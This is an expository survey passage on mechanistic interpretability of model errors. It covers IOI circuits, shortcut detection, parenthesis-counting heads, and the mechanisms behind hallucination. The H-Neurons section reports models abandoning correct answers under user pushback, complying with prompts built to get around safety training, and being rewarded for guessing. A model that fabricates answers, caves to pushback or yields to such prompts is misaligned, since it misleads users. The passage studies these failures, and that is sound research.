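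Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to an effect they call *S2 hacking*, where S2 is the second mention of the subject. It works as follows:

1. The circuit includes the heads that detect repeated names, but only at the second "John". Mean ablation removes the signals that the same heads would send from the second "Mary".
2. The subject-inhibition heads therefore receive a clear signal that "John" is repeated, but none about "Mary".
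3. They steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

The ablation thus gives the circuit information about the correct answer. The researchers who defined the circuit knew which name was the subject, and they kept the signal that this name was repeated while removing the same signal for the other name. In the full model, both signals remain, and subject-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it gives the second "John" more than twice as much attention as the second "Mary".

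S2 hacking explains why the circuit succeeds, but the full model must get the right answer some other way. It does so partly because two other subject-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model. The model also does better when the indirect object comes first, and head 2.2 attends more to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues did not fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, and left that to later work.

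When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits for the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. These connections carry information from the additional mentions of Mary. With them, the circuits' margins fell to 1.62 and 0.97, or 77% and 79% of the model's. The original study had therefore identified the right components, but neither its summary of what they do nor the isolated circuit predicted the model's behaviour on a slightly different sentence.

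### Shortcuts that test accuracy cannot reveal

A *shortcut* is a heuristic that gives right answers on familiar data by using a cue that is not what the task is about. Test questions usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same cue. A model that relies on the cue can then score as well as one that has learned the task, and there may be no wrong answers to study.

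Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, demonstrated this with 270 small transformers that judged strings of parentheses. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

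The researchers then tried strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of each symbol but are not properly nested. One group of models accepted almost all of these strings, as a model that only counts would, while another rejected most. A smaller third group classified strings by their first symbol alone. If the task is to check nesting, counting is a shortcut, and the original test could not show which models used it.

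Looking inside a model can reveal a shortcut before it causes any errors. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then applied a method they call SHIFT:

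1. They found the features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. There were 67.
2. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged whether it was relevant to the person's profession.
3. They ablated the 55 features that they judged irrelevant, such as those that promote language associated with women.
4. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

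They tested the results on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so about 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
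| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The data used to find the features contained no male nurses or female professors, the people for whom the shortcut fails. Marks and colleagues still removed most of the problem, and after retraining, their classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. This is strong evidence that studying successes can help prevent failures. These figures do not include separate fix and break rates, but profession accuracy rose by almost 27 points, so the intervention corrected far more answers than it spoiled.

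For comparison, the researchers used the balanced data to choose the 55 features with the greatest effect on gender accuracy. Removing these gave the same profession accuracy, 88.5%, but only 62.9% for the worst group. Human judgement therefore worked at least as well as selection with labelled examples. Neurons were less useful than features. Almost none were interpretable, and removing 55 chosen with the balanced data gave a profession accuracy of only 75.5%.

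SHIFT depends on people recognising an irrelevant cue. Gender is an easy case because people recognise it and agree that it should not decide the answer. A subtler cue, such as the style of the website a biography came from, could look relevant or be impossible to label. The method predicts which groups of people the classifier will get wrong, but not which individual biographies.

### When can such predictions be trusted?

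Predictions have worked best when researchers had a nearly complete account of a small model, or a narrow rule that gives a definite result for every input. Anyone can apply the one-layer network's algorithm to a new sum and check whether it loses the carry. The one-digit rule is less complete, but it identifies the difficult sums in advance. The verbal IOI algorithm does not define an answer when both names are repeated, so researchers could not use it to predict what the model would do.

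Researchers can find examples of failure in a large model even when they have only a partial account of how it works. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to place line breaks. They found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count. Like the prompt about California, these examples show that the researchers correctly understood part of the mechanism, but not how much of the model's behaviour their account covers.

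Predictions are least reliable when a component behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their parenthesis models to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed substantially in many models, rising in some and falling in others. The effects on the two kinds of string were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ran this ablation only on familiar strings, where the models are nearly always right, might conclude that the attention patterns hardly matter.

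Li and colleagues could predict which rule a model would follow on new strings from its attention to familiar ones. Models with heads that tracked nesting violations usually followed the nesting rule. Yet models followed the rule better when the researchers disrupted the attention of one common type of these heads, so those heads were working against it. An internal pattern can therefore predict a model's behaviour without causing it. This approach also needs many comparable models and a known set of possible rules, which researchers rarely have for a large language model.

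In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied language models doing tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. They found that features with a causal role in the answer were the most reliable guide to whether the model would be right on unfamiliar data. One of their methods checks whether the model's activations contain the variables it needs for a correct answer. Because the method reads the activations on a particular prompt, it can flag a likely error on that prompt, but it does not list failures in advance.

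## Can a model contain a sound mechanism and still answer wrongly?

A model can contain a component that reliably favours the right answer and still answer wrongly, because many other components also add to the logits. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found such components in language models that fail to close parentheses in computer code. They blame the errors on unreliable components that outweigh the reliable ones. They give good evidence that reliable components exist, but weaker evidence for what causes the errors.

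### Counting parentheses

Rai and colleagues gave each model a comment, such as "#print the string 454", followed by an unfinished line of Python, such as "print(str(str(454". The correct next token is ")))". Every model has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it must pick the right number in one step. The table shows how often the models picked correctly.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
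|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The models range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, but size doesn't predict these scores well. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, is the only one of them that never gets three parentheses right. Within each column, the prompts differ only in a random three-digit number, so a model that miscounts on one prompt will probably miscount on most of the others. This makes the 150 test prompts per column closer to one repeated test than to 150 separate tests.

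### Which components favour the right answer?

To score a head or neuron, the researchers multiplied its output at the last token by the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into logits. This technique, the *logit lens*, shows which tokens the component makes more likely. They counted the component as right if it favoured the correct token over the other three parenthesis tokens. They counted it as accurate on a sub-task (one, two, three or four parentheses) if it was right at least 70% of the time.

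A component that always favours "))" is right on every two-parenthesis prompt and wrong on all the others. A component that is accurate on several sub-tasks has to change its output with the prompt, which is why Rai and colleagues treat such components as parts of "sound mechanisms". They are rare among the 1,024 attention heads in CodeLlama-7b, a model for programming, where 27 heads are accurate on one sub-task, six on two, and only one on all four. That one, head 30.0, is right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averages 96%. The comparison slightly favours the head, because the head only has to rank the correct token above three others, whereas the model has to rank it above the rest of its vocabulary.

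Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, found that heads 30.0 and 27.24 in CodeLlama-7b both attend mainly to a function call that is still open. But head 27.24 is much less useful because it promotes "))" however many closing parentheses are missing. This helps when the answer is two parentheses and hurts when it is three or four.

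Neurons are further limited because each can only scale its fixed contribution or reverse its sign. For neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b, a positive activation raises both ")))" and "))))", while a negative one favours ")". Its activation averages 1.29 when the code needs four parentheses and −1.04 when it needs one, so the neuron is accurate on both sub-tasks. But it can't raise "))))" without also raising ")))", because the same fixed contribution raises both. Rai and colleagues call this *noisy promotion*. A neuron can be accurate on at most two of the four sub-tasks, since one token ranks highest when the activation is positive and another when it is negative.

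Noisy promotion was typical of heads as well. The researchers counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half the highest logit it gave any token. Some components usually promoted the correct token when it was needed (high recall), but none promoted a token only when it was correct (high precision). The model therefore reaches the right answer through the combined effect of many components that also promote wrong answers, much as a correct sum needs enough support from many heuristics.

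### Amplifying the reliable heads

If reliable components are present but outweighed, making them louder should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues developed a method for this called RASteer:

1. Rank the components by the number of sub-tasks on which they are accurate.
2. Rank those with the same number by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.
3. Multiply the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, chosen on separate prompts.

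The method amplifies the same components at every token, so it doesn't depend on how many parentheses are missing. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three- and four-parenthesis sub-tasks. With up to 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on all four sub-tasks, except that GPT-2 Small still failed on four parentheses. The fix rate was therefore close to 100% in most models, and the break rate on prompts with one or two parentheses was close to zero. Amplifying neurons instead of heads did little, especially in the smaller models.

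To check whether the method damaged other abilities, the researchers amplified the top 20 heads while three models wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. CodeLlama-7b went from 30.48% to 29.87%, which is one problem fewer, and Pythia-6.9b solved one more. Llama2-7b improved from 11.58% to 17.07%, a gain of nine problems. When the researchers amplified up to 60 heads, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

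RASteer also improved arithmetic, though usually by much less. The largest gain was in Pythia-6.9b's multiplication accuracy, which rose from 14.41% to 34.66%. Llama3-8b gained 6 points in multiplication and 2 or less in the other operations, while GPT-2 XL improved only in division. These are net changes in accuracy, so they don't show how many correct answers the method made wrong.

Rai and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on circuits, which they found by activation patching on correctly answered prompts only. This filter left no four-parenthesis prompts for any GPT-2 model, and no three-parenthesis prompts for GPT-2 XL. Even so, GPT-2 XL's correct answers to one- and two-parenthesis prompts were enough to find circuits containing heads that, when amplified, repaired its four-parenthesis errors about as well as RASteer did.

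In the smaller GPT-2 models, amplifying the circuit heads did not help with the four-parenthesis task. Some circuit heads perform intermediate steps earlier in the prompt, and amplifying them can reduce accuracy. Amplifying RASteer's top ten heads brought GPT-2 Medium to about 100% accuracy on this task, but also amplifying five such circuit heads reduced it to 4%.

### Does a successful repair prove the diagnosis?

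Amplifying a good component could correct an error regardless of its cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reliable heads favour "))))" over ")))" by 5 logits and the other components favour ")))" by 6, so the model wrongly answers ")))". Multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.5 raises their contribution to 7.5, which corrects the answer. But the same repair would work if the unreliable components were behaving normally and an earlier fault had reduced the reliable heads' contribution from 8 to 5. Turning down the unreliable components would more directly test whether they caused the error, although RASteer only turns up the reliable ones.

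Rai and colleagues found that amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads in Pythia-6.9b raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. A successful repair therefore does not identify one set of heads as the mechanism that was suppressed when the model erred. RASteer worked in GPT-2 Medium but not in GPT-2 Small, although both models have the same number of heads that are accurate on four parentheses, with similar F1 scores. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to "an unexplored factor".

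*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. It revisits an experiment in which researchers made a model more truthful by adjusting 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes on them could tell true answers from false ones. With the original adjustment, changing these heads worked much better than changing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible adjustment for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them each matched the effect of fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads.

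This objection applies only partly to RASteer, which scales what a head already produces. Scaling cannot make a random head count parentheses, so RASteer's success shows that the amplified heads carry useful information, but not why the model had made too little use of it.

A reliable mechanism can also cause errors itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a model that measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole context. A misleading code comment can distort this average and make the model close two brackets when only one is open. Such comments can cause the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Amplifying the counting mechanism would not help here and might make the error worse. Rai and colleagues' prompts are too uniform to show whether head 30.0 has a similar weakness.

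Removing the component suspected of causing an error is a stricter test, and it doesn't always correct the answer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models how often "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8. A probe can read the correct count from every layer after the initial encoding, but the MLP in layer 14 changes the leading candidate from 12 to 8. When Venkatesh removed that MLP's output, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 or 11 words, and 16 for lists of 12 or 15. In the 3-billion-parameter version, replacing a late MLP's output with an average gave the right count for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15.

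The late MLP therefore contributes to the error, but removing it does not reliably produce a correct answer. The probe's success is also weak evidence that the model has counted anything. Each extra word in these prompts adds one token, so the probe could be detecting the length of the prompt.

### Is a component faulty, or just wrong on this prompt?

Head 27.24 is helpful when the code needs two parentheses but faulty when it needs three. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found the same problem in much larger models. They studied long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but otherwise calculates correctly. In all five models they examined closely, the same few late layers wrote both the right and the wrong signs.

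In Qwen-2.5-72B, two of these layers favour a minus regardless of the correct sign. A layer between them pushes towards a plus, most strongly when the model writes one. The researchers think the model errs when nothing counteracts its tendency to write a minus. This resembles the competition that Rai and colleagues describe, but here the tendency often produces the correct sign.

To test the layers' influence, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the direction that represents "minus" from the model's activations. On determinants of 4 × 4 matrices, this changed 11 of Qwen's 39 wrong minus signs to a plus, a fix rate of 28%. It also changed 66 of 159 correct minus signs, a break rate of 42%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the break rate was 95%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed only one of 923 signs across the experiment, so the layers do influence the sign. But the intervention removes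 minus signs whether or not they are wrong. RASteer probably avoided this problem because its best heads change their output with the number of parentheses needed.

The same intervention changed only about 4% of the wrong minus signs in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Almost all of Phi-4's sign errors arise in the last quarter of the network, as in the other models, so knowing where a model produces an error is evidently not enough to correct it. About 15 layers contribute to the sign, and the wrong sign typically leads by a wide margin (a median of 17.8 logits on determinants).

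### Right and wrong answers across layers

Researchers can also apply the logit lens to the whole residual stream after each layer to see which answer scores highest at that point. An early study of this kind, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), found that later layers can replace a better answer with a worse one. The researchers gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task before asking them to classify a new text. In some prompts, every example had the wrong label.

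In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the wrong labels made little difference in the early layers. After about layer 13, accuracy kept rising for prompts with correct examples but fell for those with false ones. Removing every layer after the sixteenth raised average accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered it by 1.5 points with correct examples. Removing only the attention heads in those layers worked almost as well, while removing only the MLPs hardly helped.

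Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to *false induction heads*, which find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. The researchers picked five such heads using a toy dataset, then removed them and tested the model on 14 other datasets. This narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and false examples by 38.9% on average and barely affected accuracy with correct examples. Removing five random heads had little effect. Rai and colleagues' diagnosis lacks this kind of test. Copying a consistently swapped label may not be an error, since the examples could be read as a new labelling rule. But the later layers also reduced accuracy when the labels were random, so a new rule cannot be the whole explanation.

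Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found the opposite order, with middle layers that lean towards the wrong answer and late layers that correct it. Deng used 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a "not", which reverses the right answer. If g is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, the measure at each layer is

D = g (first prompt) − g (second prompt)

The subtraction cancels any general preference for one of the two words. The sign of D at the last layer gives the model's final decision, and a *wrong-dip* is a stretch of middle layers where D has the opposite sign. The models got at least 97% of the pairs right, so these dips were almost impossible to detect from their outputs.

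Deng weakened the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the late layers rescue the answer. On prompts about who did what to whom, this changed 29.3% of the answers in the third with the deepest dips and 3.4% in the third with the shallowest. Answers with deep dips were also the most likely to fail when Deng deleted late layers, but dip depth did not predict which answers failed when the model's weights were stored less precisely. Studying correct answers can therefore show which ones depend on a late correction, but it does not explain the mistakes of an undamaged model.

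The two studies are compatible. Late layers bring in more information from the prompt, which hurts when the examples are false and could help when the model has to take account of a "not". So the layer at which an answer appears doesn't indicate whether it is right.

The logit lens can mislead because middle layers may not store information in the form that the final matrix decodes. The wrong-dip in Llama models was 0.72 when measured with the logit lens, but only 0.023 when Deng copied the middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and checked which answer they produced. Halawi and colleagues also relied on the logit lens, but their ablations of heads support the same conclusion.

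Some answers go wrong at an even later stage. Deng gave Llama-3-8B 96 pairs of short everyday scenarios with two possible answers, labelled A and B. When the model had to generate its choice, it was right on 54% of the pairs. When Deng instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the full wording of each answer, it was right on 85%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same change raised accuracy only from 69% to 72%. Llama-3-8B apparently favoured the right answer in many of these scenarios but failed to connect it to the right letter.

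## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

A model that does not know the right answer can avoid a mistake by saying so. If it answers anyway, it may produce a *hallucination*, a fluent output that is false or refers to something that does not exist. Why the model did not decline and where the false content came from are separate questions. On the first, experiments suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, but that recognising a name can switch this default off even when the model lacks the fact the user asked for.

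### How often do models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them on factual questions about law, health, business, software and other fields. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A model that always admitted ignorance would score 0%. In autumn 2026, the leading models' scores differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

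At least one leading model probably guesses even more often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest share on the firm's list before GPT-6.2 came out, and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the firm's description implies, the model answered 22% of all questions wrong, or about 69% of those it did not get right. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, so knowing more facts evidently does not make a model better at declining.

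The tendency to guess can also change without much change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test, so they can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Researchers have studied the internal mechanism in older and mostly much smaller models, so their findings may not explain these scores.

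### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat formatting. The model does not recognise the name, but it continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, however, the model replied that it could not find a record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to later training, which discourages guessing when the model acts as an assistant.

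They then made an attribution graph for the first token of the apology and another for the same question about Michael Jordan, which the model answers correctly. Together, the graphs suggest this mechanism:

1. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology.
2. When the question contains a name, "unknown name" features also become active and strengthen the "can't answer" features.
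3. If the model recognises the name, features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

In the Batkin prompt, nothing triggers the third step. Other features still promote the names of sports, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. In the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball".

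This mechanism affects whether the model gives an answer, while the one that completes an IOI prompt computes the answer itself. A study that kept only correct answers would include the Jordan prompt and exclude the Batkin one, and would have little reason to look for features that are active by default but suppressed whenever the model answers.

### The paper Andrej Karpathy did not write

Lindsey and colleagues used this mechanism to explain an error that the model makes without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study with Lindsey, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

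None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked the information to name one of his papers.

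They tested the mechanism by strengthening or suppressing features on each prompt.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Batson's paper | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |
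| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives words such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" | Does not decline |

The first four results fit the proposed mechanism. Adding the suspected cause makes the model guess about Batkin and Batson, and removing it makes the model stop guessing about Karpathy. The last result was unexpected, because if "unknown name" features promote declining, activating them should have made the model less willing to answer. Perhaps the features for Jordan kept suppressing the "can't answer" features strongly enough to cancel the effect, but the experiment does not establish this.

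Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by much more than their normal activation on these prompts to get interesting effects. A feature that controls the answer only at several times its usual strength may have a much smaller role at its usual strength. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the explanation.

Suppressing the "known answer" features stopped the false answer about Karpathy, but it also disrupted the correct answer about Jordan. These features therefore support answering, whether or not the answer is right. A few prompts are not enough to calculate how often suppression stops false answers (the fix rate) or disrupts correct ones (the break rate). Both rates are needed because an intervention that makes a model decline every question would stop every hallucination, but it would also stop every correct answer.

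The explanation also assumes that Haiku could not have named a real paper by Karpathy. If the model had stored one but failed to retrieve it, declining would still have been better than giving a false answer, but the error would have started with the failed retrieval.

### Similar features in open models

The Karpathy case would be weak evidence by itself, but another group had already found similar features in models that anyone can download. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then gave each feature a score:

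score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A score near 1 indicates a feature for known entities, and a score near −1 a feature for unknown ones. To avoid features that respond only to, say, famous films, the researchers compared features on the category where each one separated known from unknown entities least well, and chose those that did best there. The best features were in the middle layers. The known-entity feature fires for the film *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-entity feature fires for the made-up title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

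Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any chat training. They then tested the features on the chat version with 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, while adding the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the researchers added the "known" feature. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

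The vector added in these interventions was also about twice as long as the activation it was added to, so it dominated the result. Adding random features at the same strength was a useful comparison, but an artificial signal this large does not show how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

Removing the direction of the "unknown" feature is a better test of its normal role. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in that direction, the model declined to answer far less often. At its normal strength, the direction therefore contributes to declining, at least in Gemma 2 2B.

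The features also affect how the model looks up facts. In Gemma 2, some late attention heads copy information about an entity to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known entities. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known, and adding the "known" feature increased it. An attribution graph could not reveal such an effect in Haiku, because the method takes attention weights as given.

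When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "Yes" even for unknown ones, so its replies did not reliably show whether it recognised the entity. Steering shifted these replies in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown entities.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. This made the features easier to find, but it may have removed the cases most like the Karpathy example, in which the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact.

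Such cases are common. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar dataset and found that Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others about 1,865 of 3,669 entities (51%). A mechanism that responds only to an entity's name would treat every question about such an entity the same way, so it would either allow a guess when the model lacks the fact or decline when the model has it.

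Tamoyan and colleagues tested whether a model's activations differ between individual facts it knows and those it has forgotten. They counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's top 500 predictions than near the bottom of its ranking, and as forgotten if the reverse held. A probe on Gemma 2 2B distinguished known from forgotten facts before the model answered, with 82% accuracy against a baseline of about 51%.

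The comparison is easier than it sounds, because it compares fairly likely answers with very unlikely ones. A correct token can also rank among the top 500 without being the model's answer. Even so, the activations contain some information about whether the model can recall a particular fact, not just whether the name is familiar. The probe does not show that the model uses this information when it declines to answer.

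Ferrando and colleagues found a related signal in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. They removed the questions that the model declined and looked for features whose activation differed between right and wrong answers. The best one usually responds to text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". It can distinguish a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. So in some cases, the model answers even though its activations contain a sign of uncertainty.

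### Neurons that predict false answers

A different approach is to start with hallucinations and look for neurons that are more active when they occur. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, did this in six models:

1. They asked each model trivia questions ten times each, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining.
2. They located the words that contained the actual answer, leaving out phrases such as "The answer is".
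3. For each neuron, they divided the size of its output by the size of the whole MLP layer's output, and averaged this share over the answer words.
4. They trained a classifier to detect the answer words of wrong responses. The training method set the weights of nearly all neurons to zero.
5. They called the neurons that kept a positive weight *H-Neurons*.

They then tested the classifier on new responses, half of them false. The table shows its accuracy and, in parentheses, that of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons.

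| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | Trivia | Biomedicine | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
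| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

Remarkably, very few neurons carry a lot of information, and neurons chosen on trivia also work on biomedical questions. The main exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", where the classifier did worse than chance. The very high scores elsewhere in that column may reflect an easier task. An invented medicine has no manufacturer, so a response that is not a hallucination presumably declines or questions the premise, and the classifier may only have to tell an answer from a refusal.

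These accuracies would be less impressive in ordinary use, where false answers may be much rarer. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are false, and the classifier is right 80% of the time on both true and false answers. It will flag 80 false answers and 180 true ones, so more than two thirds of the answers it flags will be true.

### Does predicting a hallucination explain it?

A neuron can predict hallucinations without causing them. Questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten probably involve rarer names and subjects than those it always gets right, so a neuron that responded to rarity would help the classifier, as would one that responded to low confidence in the next word. Gao and colleagues measured the neurons while the model was producing its answer, when it had already failed to decline, whereas Haiku's "can't answer" features act at the first token of the reply.

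To look for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. They proposed that these neurons drive *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and measured it in four ways:

- whether the model answers a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers;
- whether it accepts false information in the prompt;
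- whether it abandons a right answer when the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?";
- whether it gives harmful information when a prompt is designed to get around its safety training.

All four generally rose when the researchers amplified the neurons and fell when they suppressed them. The effects were larger in smaller models. The relationship was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, amplification at first made the model more likely to give up a right answer, but stronger amplification made it less likely. Gao and colleagues think large changes may push a model into states it does not normally reach.

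This is evidence that the neurons influence behaviour, and over-compliance plausibly connects hallucination with the other three problems. But the four measures are not equally convincing. In the test with false information, the prompt supplies a made-up claim and the model has to answer on that basis. The benchmark counts following the prompt as correct, so a higher score could just mean that the model follows instructions better.

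More importantly, these tests do not measure how often suppressing the neurons stops a false answer to an ordinary factual question. Measuring this would require a break rate and a fix rate that also counts refusals. Gao and colleagues did consider accuracy on trivia when choosing how many neurons to include, to avoid damaging the model. But they acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons does not control hallucination effectively, and that any remedy has to keep the model useful.

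If a successful intervention showed that H-Neurons make a model more willing to answer in general, they could contribute to its false answer about Karpathy, but they would not explain why it declined to name a paper by Batson. Explaining that difference requires something that varies with the question, as the "known entity" features do. Nobody has shown how the two findings are related. H-Neurons might weaken the "can't answer" features, strengthen the pathways that produce an answer, or do something else.

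### Rewards for guessing

Gao and colleagues also applied their classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the same models. The H-Neurons still distinguished false answers from true ones better than chance. In most of the models, later training had changed these neurons less than the average neuron. Both results suggest that the neurons' role developed while the models were learning to predict text, before anyone trained them to be helpful. Haiku's behaviour fits this, since the model guessed Batkin's sport immediately without chat formatting.

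Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that both training and scoring reward a model for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly criticized benchmarks that give credit for right answers but don't penalize wrong ones. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points, which is better than declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess averages −0.8 points, and guessing scores better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

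This account is compatible with an internal mechanism. Rewards for guessing could explain why a model answers too readily overall, but they do not explain why Haiku guessed about Karpathy and not about Batson. That depends on how the model processed each name. Training might connect the rewards to the mechanism by setting how much recognition it takes to suppress the "can't answer" features. If training strongly rewarded answering, even the weak recognition in the Karpathy prompt might be enough.

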